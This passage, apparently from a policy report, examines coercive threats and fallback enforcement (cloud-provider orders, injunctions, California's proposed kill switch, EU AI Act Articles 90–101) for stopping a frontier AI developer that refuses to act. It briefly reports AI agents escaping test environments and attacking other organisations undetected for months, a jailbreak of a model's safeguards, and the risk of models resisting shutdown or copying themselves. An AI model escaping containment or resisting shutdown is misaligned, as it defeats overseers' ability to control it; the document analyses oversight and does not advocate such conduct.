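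On 20 August 2012, a reporter asked President Obama about Syria's chemical weapons. He replied that moving or using "a whole bunch" of them would cross a red line for the United States and change his calculus. He did not specify a quantity or say what he would do. The Pentagon estimated that year that securing the weapons could take 75,000 troops, but nobody was preparing to send them.

Syria's government tested the line with small attacks. In June 2013 the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale, and promised the rebels more help. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The American government estimated that the attack killed more than 1,400 people.

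By then American destroyers were in range for a limited strike, but there were not enough votes to approve one. The British parliament refused on 29 August to support military action. Two days later Obama said that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress, where he was heading for defeat. On 9 September a reporter asked the secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Syria could still avoid an attack. Kerry said that it could by giving up all its chemical weapons within a week, but that it would not do so. Russia took up the idea that day and reached an agreement with the United States by 14 September.

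The improvised deal achieved more than the strike was likely to. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014. Bombing would have punished the government but left most of the stockpile in place. The threat of force presumably helped, since Syria's leaders could see the destroyers and could not be sure how Congress would vote.

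But Syria did not declare everything. Its forces also attacked with chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses and was not part of the declared stockpile. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Under the UN resolution behind the deal, the Security Council was supposed to impose measures if Syria cheated, but that required another vote, which Syria's ally Russia could veto and did. After Khan Shaykhun the United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base without waiting for the Council, and another chemical attack followed a year later.

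### Two attempts in Haiti

One success in Sechser's data is an American threat against Haiti, where generals had overthrown the elected president in 1991. The United States tried twice to remove them, which lets us compare a badly prepared attempt with a well-prepared one.

In July 1993, under an oil and arms embargo, Haiti's generals agreed to give up power that October. The United States sent a ship carrying about 200 lightly armed American and Canadian troops to help with the transition. A small armed crowd met it at the dock in Port-au-Prince. The ship turned around the next day, and the generals stayed in power.

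In July 1994 the UN authorised an invasion of Haiti. The United States assembled about 20,000 troops, and on 15 September President Clinton told Haiti's ruling generals on television to leave or be forced out. Three days later former President Carter was still negotiating with them when planes full of paratroopers took off. The generals agreed to go and were promised an amnesty. American troops landed unopposed, and the generals' leader, Raoul Cédras, left for Panama in October.

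Preparation seems to have made the difference, since the target and the main demand were the same. But the UN had also imposed a nearly complete trade embargo in May 1994, and Carter could offer the generals a safe way out. A single case cannot show how much each of these mattered. Clinton lacked the kind of congressional authorisation that Obama later sought, but he was ready to invade without it.

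Choosing a case because it succeeded also makes preparation look more effective than it is. Sechser lists 81 threats that failed despite a show of force. In one well-known refusal, Saddam Hussein kept his troops in Kuwait after the United States and its allies demanded in 1990 that Iraq leave and assembled an enormous army nearby. The threat failed, but the allies had a fallback plan that did not need his consent, and they drove his troops out.

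### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It set a deadline for Anthropic to remove restrictions, which Anthropic defended as safety measures and refused to remove. Although the threat was not a safety warning, it is an example of a frontier developer refusing a state's demand.

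The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

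Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Both announcements allowed the department to keep using Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Anthropic about a contract, "I think we are very close here."

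The government had prepared very little. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after the president and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record contains nothing about which ones the department considered. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair procedure, and had exceeded what the statute allowed. The court rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to choose another supplier.

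The Pentagon did better in Washington, where Anthropic had challenged a designation under a different statute. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

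The government argues that the armed forces cannot let a supplier decide which lawful operations its product will support. A spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* denied that the department wanted mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps such control.

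Anthropic replies that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also showed in California, and was not contradicted, that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

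On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed similar rulings before. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the California judgment forbids the wider boycott.

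The ultimatum failed to compel Anthropic, which still refused even though it expected the full measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It may have done more to deter other companies. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

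### Why the threats failed

Clearview's case is the clearest example of a threat without *legal reach*, because the authorities could impose fines but had no practical way to collect them. Most frontier developers earn money in Europe and would find it harder to walk away from a fine. Even so, a regulator should find out which of the developer's assets, customers and managers it could reach before it names a sanction.

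The Pentagon's dependence on Claude weakened its threat against Anthropic. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply and his own department about 180 days to remove Claude, so for six months the ban would hurt users he was responsible for. Truman was in a stronger position with the French because they needed American supplies more than he needed their troops in Italy. Before setting the developer's deadline, a regulator that wants to withdraw a model from hospitals should know how long it would take to replace.

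*A lack of staff* makes every threat slower to carry out and easier to doubt, though it did not decide any of these cases by itself. Syria is an extreme example, because dealing with its weapons might have required 75,000 troops. Regulators are more likely to run out of lawyers and engineers, or to spend months on a draft, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

A target may also prefer the sanction to compliance. Clearview would have had to find and delete the faces of people in Europe, while ignoring the fines has so far cost it little. Anthropic faced a much heavier sanction, but it told the Pentagon that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. How much a target gains by refusing depends on what it values, so a regulator that considers only money may set the sanction too low for a developer that cares about something else.

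Some targets refuse because they cannot back down without humiliation. Anthropic had publicly defended its two limits for weeks, and Hegseth had publicly said that the military would not use models with such limits, so both were in this position. The government also weakened its assurance that complying would avert punishment. The California court took one of the government's later filings as conceding that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the terms on 27 February, because the department would still have feared secret changes to the model. Nobody knows whether Anthropic expected that in February, but a target that did would have had no reason to comply. By contrast, Haiti's generals got an amnesty, and Syria could present its disarmament as an agreement with Russia. A regulator can offer an AI developer something similar by letting it announce the suspension of its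 tests as its own precaution.

The remaining cause is *reversal in court*. The Pentagon lost in California mainly because the court found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which planning could not have made lawful. Planning might still have prevented some of the other faults the court found, such as punishing the company without first giving it a chance to respond. Even a regulator with a good case can lose years to an appeal. Nearly three and a half years after fining Clearview, the British regulator had established only that it had the authority to act, and the tribunal still had to hear the rest of the company's appeal. A delay that long would far exceed the 30 weeks the invented developer needs to collect its €1.5 billion.

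## Measures that work without the developer's consent

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case pays its fine, appeals and keeps testing. Every sanction so far has depended on the developer choosing to stop. Under its fallback plan, the regulator now has to stop the tests through someone else, such as the company that rents computers to the developer.

### What the plan has to contain

The regulator needs legal authority for the exact measure it intends to use. The power to fine a company doesn't include the power to switch off its servers, and the Pentagon lost in court in California partly because it had gone beyond what its statute allowed. Lawyers should draft the order before the regulator sends the warning, because they may find that no law supports the order.

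The plan also needs a measure that does not depend on the developer. One way to check is to imagine that all of the developer's employees refuse to help. Ordering the developer to stop would then achieve nothing, but ordering its cloud provider to disconnect the test environment could still work.

*Trained staff* have to carry out the measure. The regulator's engineers must be able to find the machines that run the tests among thousands of others, copy the logs before anyone cuts the power, and confirm that the model has stopped. A regulator that doesn't employ such people can borrow them from other agencies or auditors, but only if the contracts are ready.

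Users need substitutes if the regulator cuts off a model. Nobody outside the company relies on the invented developer's tests, but hospitals may rely on a model it has already released. The regulator should find out which hospitals do, how long each would take to switch, and whether rival developers have enough computers to serve them all at once. If switching takes six weeks, the regulator could exempt the hospitals for that long and cut off everyone else.

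*Court review* protects the developer from the regulator's mistakes. Judges are also more likely to uphold an order if the developer got a prompt hearing.

Finally, the plan needs *a condition for lifting the measure*, in this case an outside inspector's confirmation that the environment is sealed. The condition assures the developer that the measure will end and stops officials from prolonging it out of habit or caution.

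### Orders to cloud providers

Many developers train and run their models on computers they rent from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A regulator with the necessary powers could order the provider to disconnect some of those machines from the internet or to suspend the developer's accounts. In the invented case, the provider would first save the logs and cut the test environment's connection. It would suspend the machines only if that wasn't enough.

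A provider knows which machines a customer rents but not necessarily what they are used for, so without the developer's help it may switch off too much or too little. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep a current list of where they run their riskiest tests and to give the provider a copy. The law should also prevent the developer from suing a provider for breach of contract for obeying an order to switch machines off.

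A provider that sells access to a developer's model may know about a danger before the regulator does, but it also loses money when the model goes offline. In June 2026 somebody found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) cites a CNN report that Amazon was the partner that found it. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

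Orders to cloud providers don't work against a developer that owns its data centres. The regulator would have to go to the network carriers or get a warrant to enter the building. If the data centre is abroad, the regulator needs another government's help. A developer may also keep a copy of the model with a second provider, so the regulator should send its orders to every provider at the same time.

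### Blocking access, and the case of Grok

A government can order internet providers to block a service and app stores to remove it. This works even if the developer has no office or assets in the country.

Several governments tried blocking in January 2026. Users of X, a social network in the same group as xAI, had found that the Grok chatbot would edit photographs of real women and children to remove most of their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 270,000 a day. Governments chose different tools:

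| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 January | Malaysia's communications regulator | Sent notices demanding safeguards. The reply relied mainly on users reporting bad images |
| 9 January | xAI and X | Limited image requests to Grok on X to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X |
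| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, and sent his letter two days later |
| 14 January | xAI and X | Announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes |
| Mid-January | The Philippines | Blocked Grok for several days |
| 23 January | Malaysia | Lifted its block |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |
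| 1 February | Indonesia | Lifted its block, with conditions |

The companies made their main change four days after the first country blocked Grok and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. They were under so much pressure that week that nobody can say how much the blocks contributed. The limit to paying users came before any country had blocked Grok, so bad publicity and the fear of worse were probably enough to prompt that earlier step.

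The blocks had one clear advantage over the investigations because they interrupted the service at once, and each government could offer to restore it in exchange for safeguards. All three did so within about three weeks. An investigation leaves the service running until the regulator reaches a decision, which may take months or years. But it produces evidence and can lead to harsher measures. Ofcom, for example, can ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with a service.

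Governments gave up little by blocking Grok because their citizens could use other chatbots. The blocks were also easy to evade with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, or by using Grok inside X, which stayed online. A block in Malaysia doesn't stop someone in another country from using Grok to undress a photograph of a Malaysian woman. The safeguards were also imperfect. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January still got sexualised images, even after telling it that the people shown did not consent.

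Blocking would be a poor choice in the invented case because, like removal from the EU market, it would not stop the tests.

### Injunctions and administrators

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can punish disobedience with fines or prison, and managers who would tolerate a fine on their company may not be willing to go to jail. Before issuing a preliminary injunction, an American federal court normally considers whether the party asking for it is likely to win the case, whether that party would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, how the harm to the two sides compares, and what the public interest requires. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, usually for up to 14 days.

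An injunction still depends partly on the developer's cooperation, because the developer has to obey it. However, the order can also bind a cloud provider that knowingly helps the developer defy it. An injunction stops working if the developer's managers and the computers it uses are all outside the court's reach.

Judges also need to be able to specify what they are forbidding. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze the development of frontier AI. A judge who agreed would have to decide whether development includes fixing faults in existing models or testing them for dangerous behaviour. An order to stop testing in one leaky environment would raise fewer such questions.

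A harsher option is to put someone else in charge of the company, as regulators already do with failing banks. When California closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, it appointed the FDIC to take over. The FDIC offered the bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay, moved the deposits into a temporary bank, and gave customers access to their money on Monday.

The FDIC could move so quickly because it had the legal power, the experience and the money. Large banks' living wills are meant to make a takeover easier by listing the services that have to continue and the contracts and staff they depend on. An AI developer's living will would list where it stores each model's weights, who holds the passwords, and which engineers can stop a training run safely. It would also make sure that cloud contracts stayed in force under an administrator. Otherwise, the cloud provider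 might switch off the computers while hospitals were still using them.

An administrator can replace the chief executive in a day but cannot replace a few hundred specialised engineers. If the engineers resign, the administrator may be able to shut the models down but not repair them. The legal basis for intervening is also weaker than in banking, where the authorities usually step in because the bank is failing. A developer that ignores a safety warning may be extremely profitable, and its owners would demand compensation.

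The company's home government may retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and a court soon suspended its chief executive and placed nearly all its shares with a custodian. China stopped exports from the Chinese factory that finishes most of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers ran short of them. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November. If an AI developer's computers or key staff were abroad, its administrator could face the same problem.

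### Recalling a model

A recall withdraws a product that people are already using. Recalling an AI model that runs on the developer's servers is much easier than recalling a car, because users don't have to return anything. But the developer itself normally has to switch the model off, and if it refuses, the regulator needs one of the other measures.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may sell or show to foreigners, to achieve something close to a recall. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, it forbade Anthropic to let any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, use Fable 5 or its more powerful version, Mythos 5, without permission. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that complying meant disabling both models for everyone.

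National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Users could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. But companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find and redirect every request to it, and some may not have known everywhere they used it.

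The measure was fast but badly designed. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to infer that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes Anthropic's complaint that it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic thought this a poor reason to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people. Two days earlier it had called for the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks, so it was objecting only to how officials had used such a power.

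The government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with officials on standards for future models. NDTV Profit notes that neither side explained what had changed technically, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the danger had passed or the two sides had just made a deal. Ghaffary and Eastland add that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. If Anthropic had refused to comply, the government might have had to answer those questions in court while the models stayed online.

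### Models that anyone can copy

No order can recall a model once its weights are public. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without the developer's servers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A government can order websites to stop offering the weights and cloud providers to stop running the model, which would keep it away from some casual users. But the government cannot find every copy on private machines and has no authority over copies abroad. The same limits apply if someone steals the weights and passes them on.

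After that, the sensible course is to protect whatever the model could be used to attack. If it is good at finding faults in software, the government can warn the owners of that software and help them repair it. If it could help someone make a virus, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders more carefully. These measures are useful anyway, but they are slow, and they have to work against everyone who has a copy of the model.

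A model that a known customer has installed on its own servers is easier to deal with, because the customer can shut it down. The Pentagon, for example, can shut down the copies of Claude on its systems even though Anthropic can't. To make other customers shut down their copies, a regulator would need a list of such installations and the power to give orders to customers as well as to the developer.

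### California's shutdown proposal

California has proposed an emergency power that contains most parts of a fallback plan. An earlier bill, SB 1047 (2024), would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, among other precautions, according to a California Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but he returned to the idea in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked other organisations, as described in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

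In California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, Newsom asked the state's Government Operations Agency for advice by 16 November on several changes to the law. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with ongoing checks by an independent organisation. The agency consulted four outside experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

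Under the proposal, state officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). An existing state law, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident with a frontier model. If the legislature keeps that definition, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall short of it, and officials would have to rely on the risk of losing control.

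According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the developer would be responsible for containing a failure as soon as it discovered one. The state would intervene only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, when the developer was unable or unwilling to act. Letting the developer act first is sensible because it knows its own systems best, and because a refusal is easier to prove than a danger. But the law would need to set a deadline, perhaps of a few hours, so that officials would know when they could step in.

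The developer would also have to report serious incidents to the state sooner. Al Bayan reports that the time limit would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent. These limits help only if the developer notices the incident, and Newsom's order mentions agents that hacked other companies "undetected for months".

Developers would need to work out protocols with their cloud providers for stopping a training run, disabling agents and restricting access to a model. Independent organisations would test these protocols regularly and check that a model couldn't resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state would license these organisations and see their unredacted findings.

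A test is of little use if the tester fears the developer. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The agency therefore suggests that the state consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation, and wants the state to be able to revoke an auditor's licence for a lack of independence or expertise.

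A shutdown order would take effect at once, before any court had reviewed it. The developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, shutting everything down only as a last resort, and they would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

The invented case shows what this rule would mean in practice. At the earlier figures of a 0.5% daily risk and €10 billion of damage, the expected damage is about €345 million a week. The regulator can choose between three measures:

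| Measure | Cost per week | Share of the risk removed | Expected damage left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0% | €345 million | €345 million |
| Repair the known faulty connection only | €5 million | 80% | €69 million | €74 million |
| Suspend all tests in the environment | €50 million | 100% | €0 | €50 million |
| Shut down all the developer's models | €385 million | 100% | €0 | €385 million |

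Repairing one connection is the mildest measure, but it doesn't remove the threat. Suspending the tests does, so officials following the rule would choose it. Shutting down every model would cost the developer its whole turnover, about €385 million a week. That is more than the damage it would prevent, even without counting the hospitals' losses. But if officials don't know which environment is leaking, they may have to start with the harshest measure and relax it as they learn more. Tested protocols would make that less likely.

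After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would hold an inquiry, identify the lessons and update its safety guidance. A separate recommendation would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

None of this is law. California can sue OpenAI, as it did the same week, and can fine developers under its existing safety law, but it can't order an immediate shutdown of this kind until the legislature passes a bill. CalMatters reports that legislators can introduce one from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

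### Objections to a shutdown power

The trigger may be too vague. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "emergency" is a matter of judgement rather than measurement, so whoever has the power will have to decide under pressure what it means. The same criticism fairly applies to "imminent catastrophic threat".

American mining law offers a better definition. A federal law of 1977 makes inspectors stop surface mining at once if it is an imminent danger to the public, which means roughly that it could be expected to do serious physical harm before anyone could put it right. In the invented case the repair takes 30 weeks. At a daily risk of 0.5%, the chance of an escape before the repair is finished is

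1 − 0.995<sup>210</sup> ≈ 65%,

which is imminent by any standard. At 0.01% a day it is about 2%, which would be harder to defend. The legislature would still have to decide how high the chance must be, but officials would at least know what they had to estimate.

Developers can also object on due-process grounds that the state could take away their business before they had a chance to answer. The mining companies made the same argument, and the Supreme Court rejected it in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). It held that public safety justified acting first because the companies could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The government had to decide requests for temporary relief within five days. California's proposal has a similar structure, although developers might also argue that a model's output, unlike mining, is speech.

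As before, acting first is worthwhile at a daily risk of 0.5% but not at 0.01%. At 0.5%, waiting two weeks for a hearing leads to expected damage of €678 million, while stopping the tests costs €100 million. Acting first is therefore cheaper as long as fewer than about 85% of warnings are mistaken, even if the real risk is zero whenever a warning is mistaken. At little expense, the law could also require the state to give the developer written evidence within a day, and make the order expire automatically if the state misses a hearing date.

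A more worrying objection is that officials might use the power against a company they dislike. The California court found that the federal government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and a future governor could be tempted to do the same. To guard against this, officials would need compelling evidence, and would have to choose the mildest sufficient measure and justify both in court. The inquiry is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the Office of Emergency Services, which would hold it, is part of the governor's administration. An independent body should hold the inquiry instead.

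The federal government may also try to stop California from having this power. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, replies that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Congress does have that authority, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Shutdown orders are not on that list, but California's would rely on all three. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

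A shutdown in California also raises a question of fairness, because it could cut off users around the world who have no vote in the state. But a catastrophe would affect people outside the state too, and Congress has not yet passed its own emergency power, although three members outlined one on 19 November.

### How ready governments are

The Future Society's 2025 Athens Roundtable, an international meeting on AI governance, found that the capacity to respond to a serious AI incident exists "on paper only". California's written rules are still incomplete. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that independent verification organisations must meet, so the organisations that are supposed to test the kill switch can't yet apply for approval.

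No government seems to have publicly rehearsed shutting down a frontier model against its developer's will. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies talked through security incidents involving AI, and in January 2025 it published a playbook based on them. The playbook explains how companies can share information voluntarily, which is useful when a developer wants help but not when it refuses to stop.

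The order to Anthropic in June showed that a developer can take two frontier models offline for every customer at short notice, and that many customers will have no plan for it, but not whether officials could have done the same without Anthropic's help. They would have had to take the models off Anthropic's own website and partner platforms such as Amazon's, while answering calls from companies whose software had stopped working, all on a Friday evening. Officials could run an exercise to measure how long that takes.

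## What the European Union can do to a developer that refuses

Unlike California, the EU already has a law that lets officials demand the withdrawal of a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The Act lets the Commission escalate from asking questions to imposing a fine, but almost nothing in it requires the Commission to do so.

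### The rungs in the Act

Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 of the EU AI Act set out the main steps. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds procedural details such as time limits. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| Step | Who decides | What the developer can contest | What refusal costs | Deadline |
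|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about a model (Article 90) | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts | Nothing yet, since an alert asks nothing of it | Nothing | None for the Commission's response |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | The deadline, by asking for more time | A fine | The Commission sets one for the answer |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, where member states sit | The experts' independence, and the deadline | A fine | The Commission sets one for access |
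| Corrective measures, up to withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission | The need for them, by offering commitments instead | A fine | The article sets none |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | The preliminary findings, then the fine itself in court | The Commission or a member state can enforce payment | At least 21 days to answer the findings |

Developers can generally challenge binding Commission decisions in the EU's courts, although these articles mention court review only for fines.

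Under Article 90, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can send the Commission an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Sending one takes a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Because an alert is a formal act, it could serve as a trigger for a response decided in advance, but Article 90 only provides that the Commission "may" use its powers afterwards, so it could also do nothing.

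Most cases will begin with a request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act requires the Commission to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. The developer "shall supply" the answer and is responsible for any errors, even if its lawyers wrote it. A developer that needs more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The procedural regulation does not limit the number of extensions, so a developer could gain months if the Commission kept granting them.

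Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The procedural regulation lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights and the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. In the invented case, evaluators with this access could probably find the faulty connection themselves.

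The Commission chooses the outside experts and considers any contracts they have had with developers in the previous 12 months. The experts should therefore feel less of the "soft pressure" that California's senators heard about. A developer can object to an expert, but it must prove a lack of independence or expertise "manifestly and unequivocally" to have the expert removed on those grounds.

The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the harshest powers and the least detail. It lets the Commission request three kinds of measure. The first requires a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for models with systemic risk. The second is mitigation, which the Commission can request only after an evaluation has raised "serious and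 substantiated concern". The Commission would probably have to use this measure to get a leaky test environment repaired. The third is restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, for which the article requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

As the law is written, the Commission could request a recall with less preparation than it would need to request a repair, but a court would probably ask why it had not tried something milder.

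Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". That declaration would give the developer its assurance in writing. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the closed proceedings under the procedural regulation.

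Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which should protect a developer that failed to comply because its inspector fell ill. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and consider a written reply of up to 50 pages.

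If the developer appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so appealing carries some risk. The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ends to impose a fine, and most investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer therefore can't expect to avoid a fine by waiting, though such a long time limit also gives the Commission no reason to act quickly.

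### Where the ladder stops

A developer that ignores a request to withdraw its model faces the same maximum fine as one that ignores a questionnaire. For the invented developer, the maximum is €600 million. It would lose roughly that much in 6 to 12 weeks off the EU market, depending on how much it saved in costs. If it expected the withdrawal to last longer, it would lose less money by paying the fine and continuing to sell, unless the Commission could fine it again.

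The Act is unclear about repeated fines. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when explaining how to set the amount, but the sentence granting the power covers only fines. The Act also does not settle whether the Commission can fine each refusal separately. If it can, refusing to provide information, give access and withdraw the model could cost the invented developer up to €1.8 billion, more than the €1.5 billion it hopes to gain. The first developer fined twice will presumably ask a court to decide.

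None of these five articles lets the Commission bypass the developer and act through its cloud provider. A fallback plan would need another law to grant that power.

The procedural regulation gives the Commission a faster option, the EU's nearest equivalent to California's emergency shutdown order. The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It only has to find that the developer appears to have broken the Act, and doesn't have to evaluate the model first.

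The Commission's power to order interim measures may be weak. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission can't give itself that power in a regulation about procedure. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the developer for the original breach.

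An interim order to keep a model off the market would still let its developer test it, and it is uncertain how far the Act covers tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, but KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that Article 55 obliges developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them.

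The second argument seems stronger if the escaped model is already on sale in Europe than if the developer has never released it. That is awkward for a regulator worried about tests, because the most capable models are usually unreleased.

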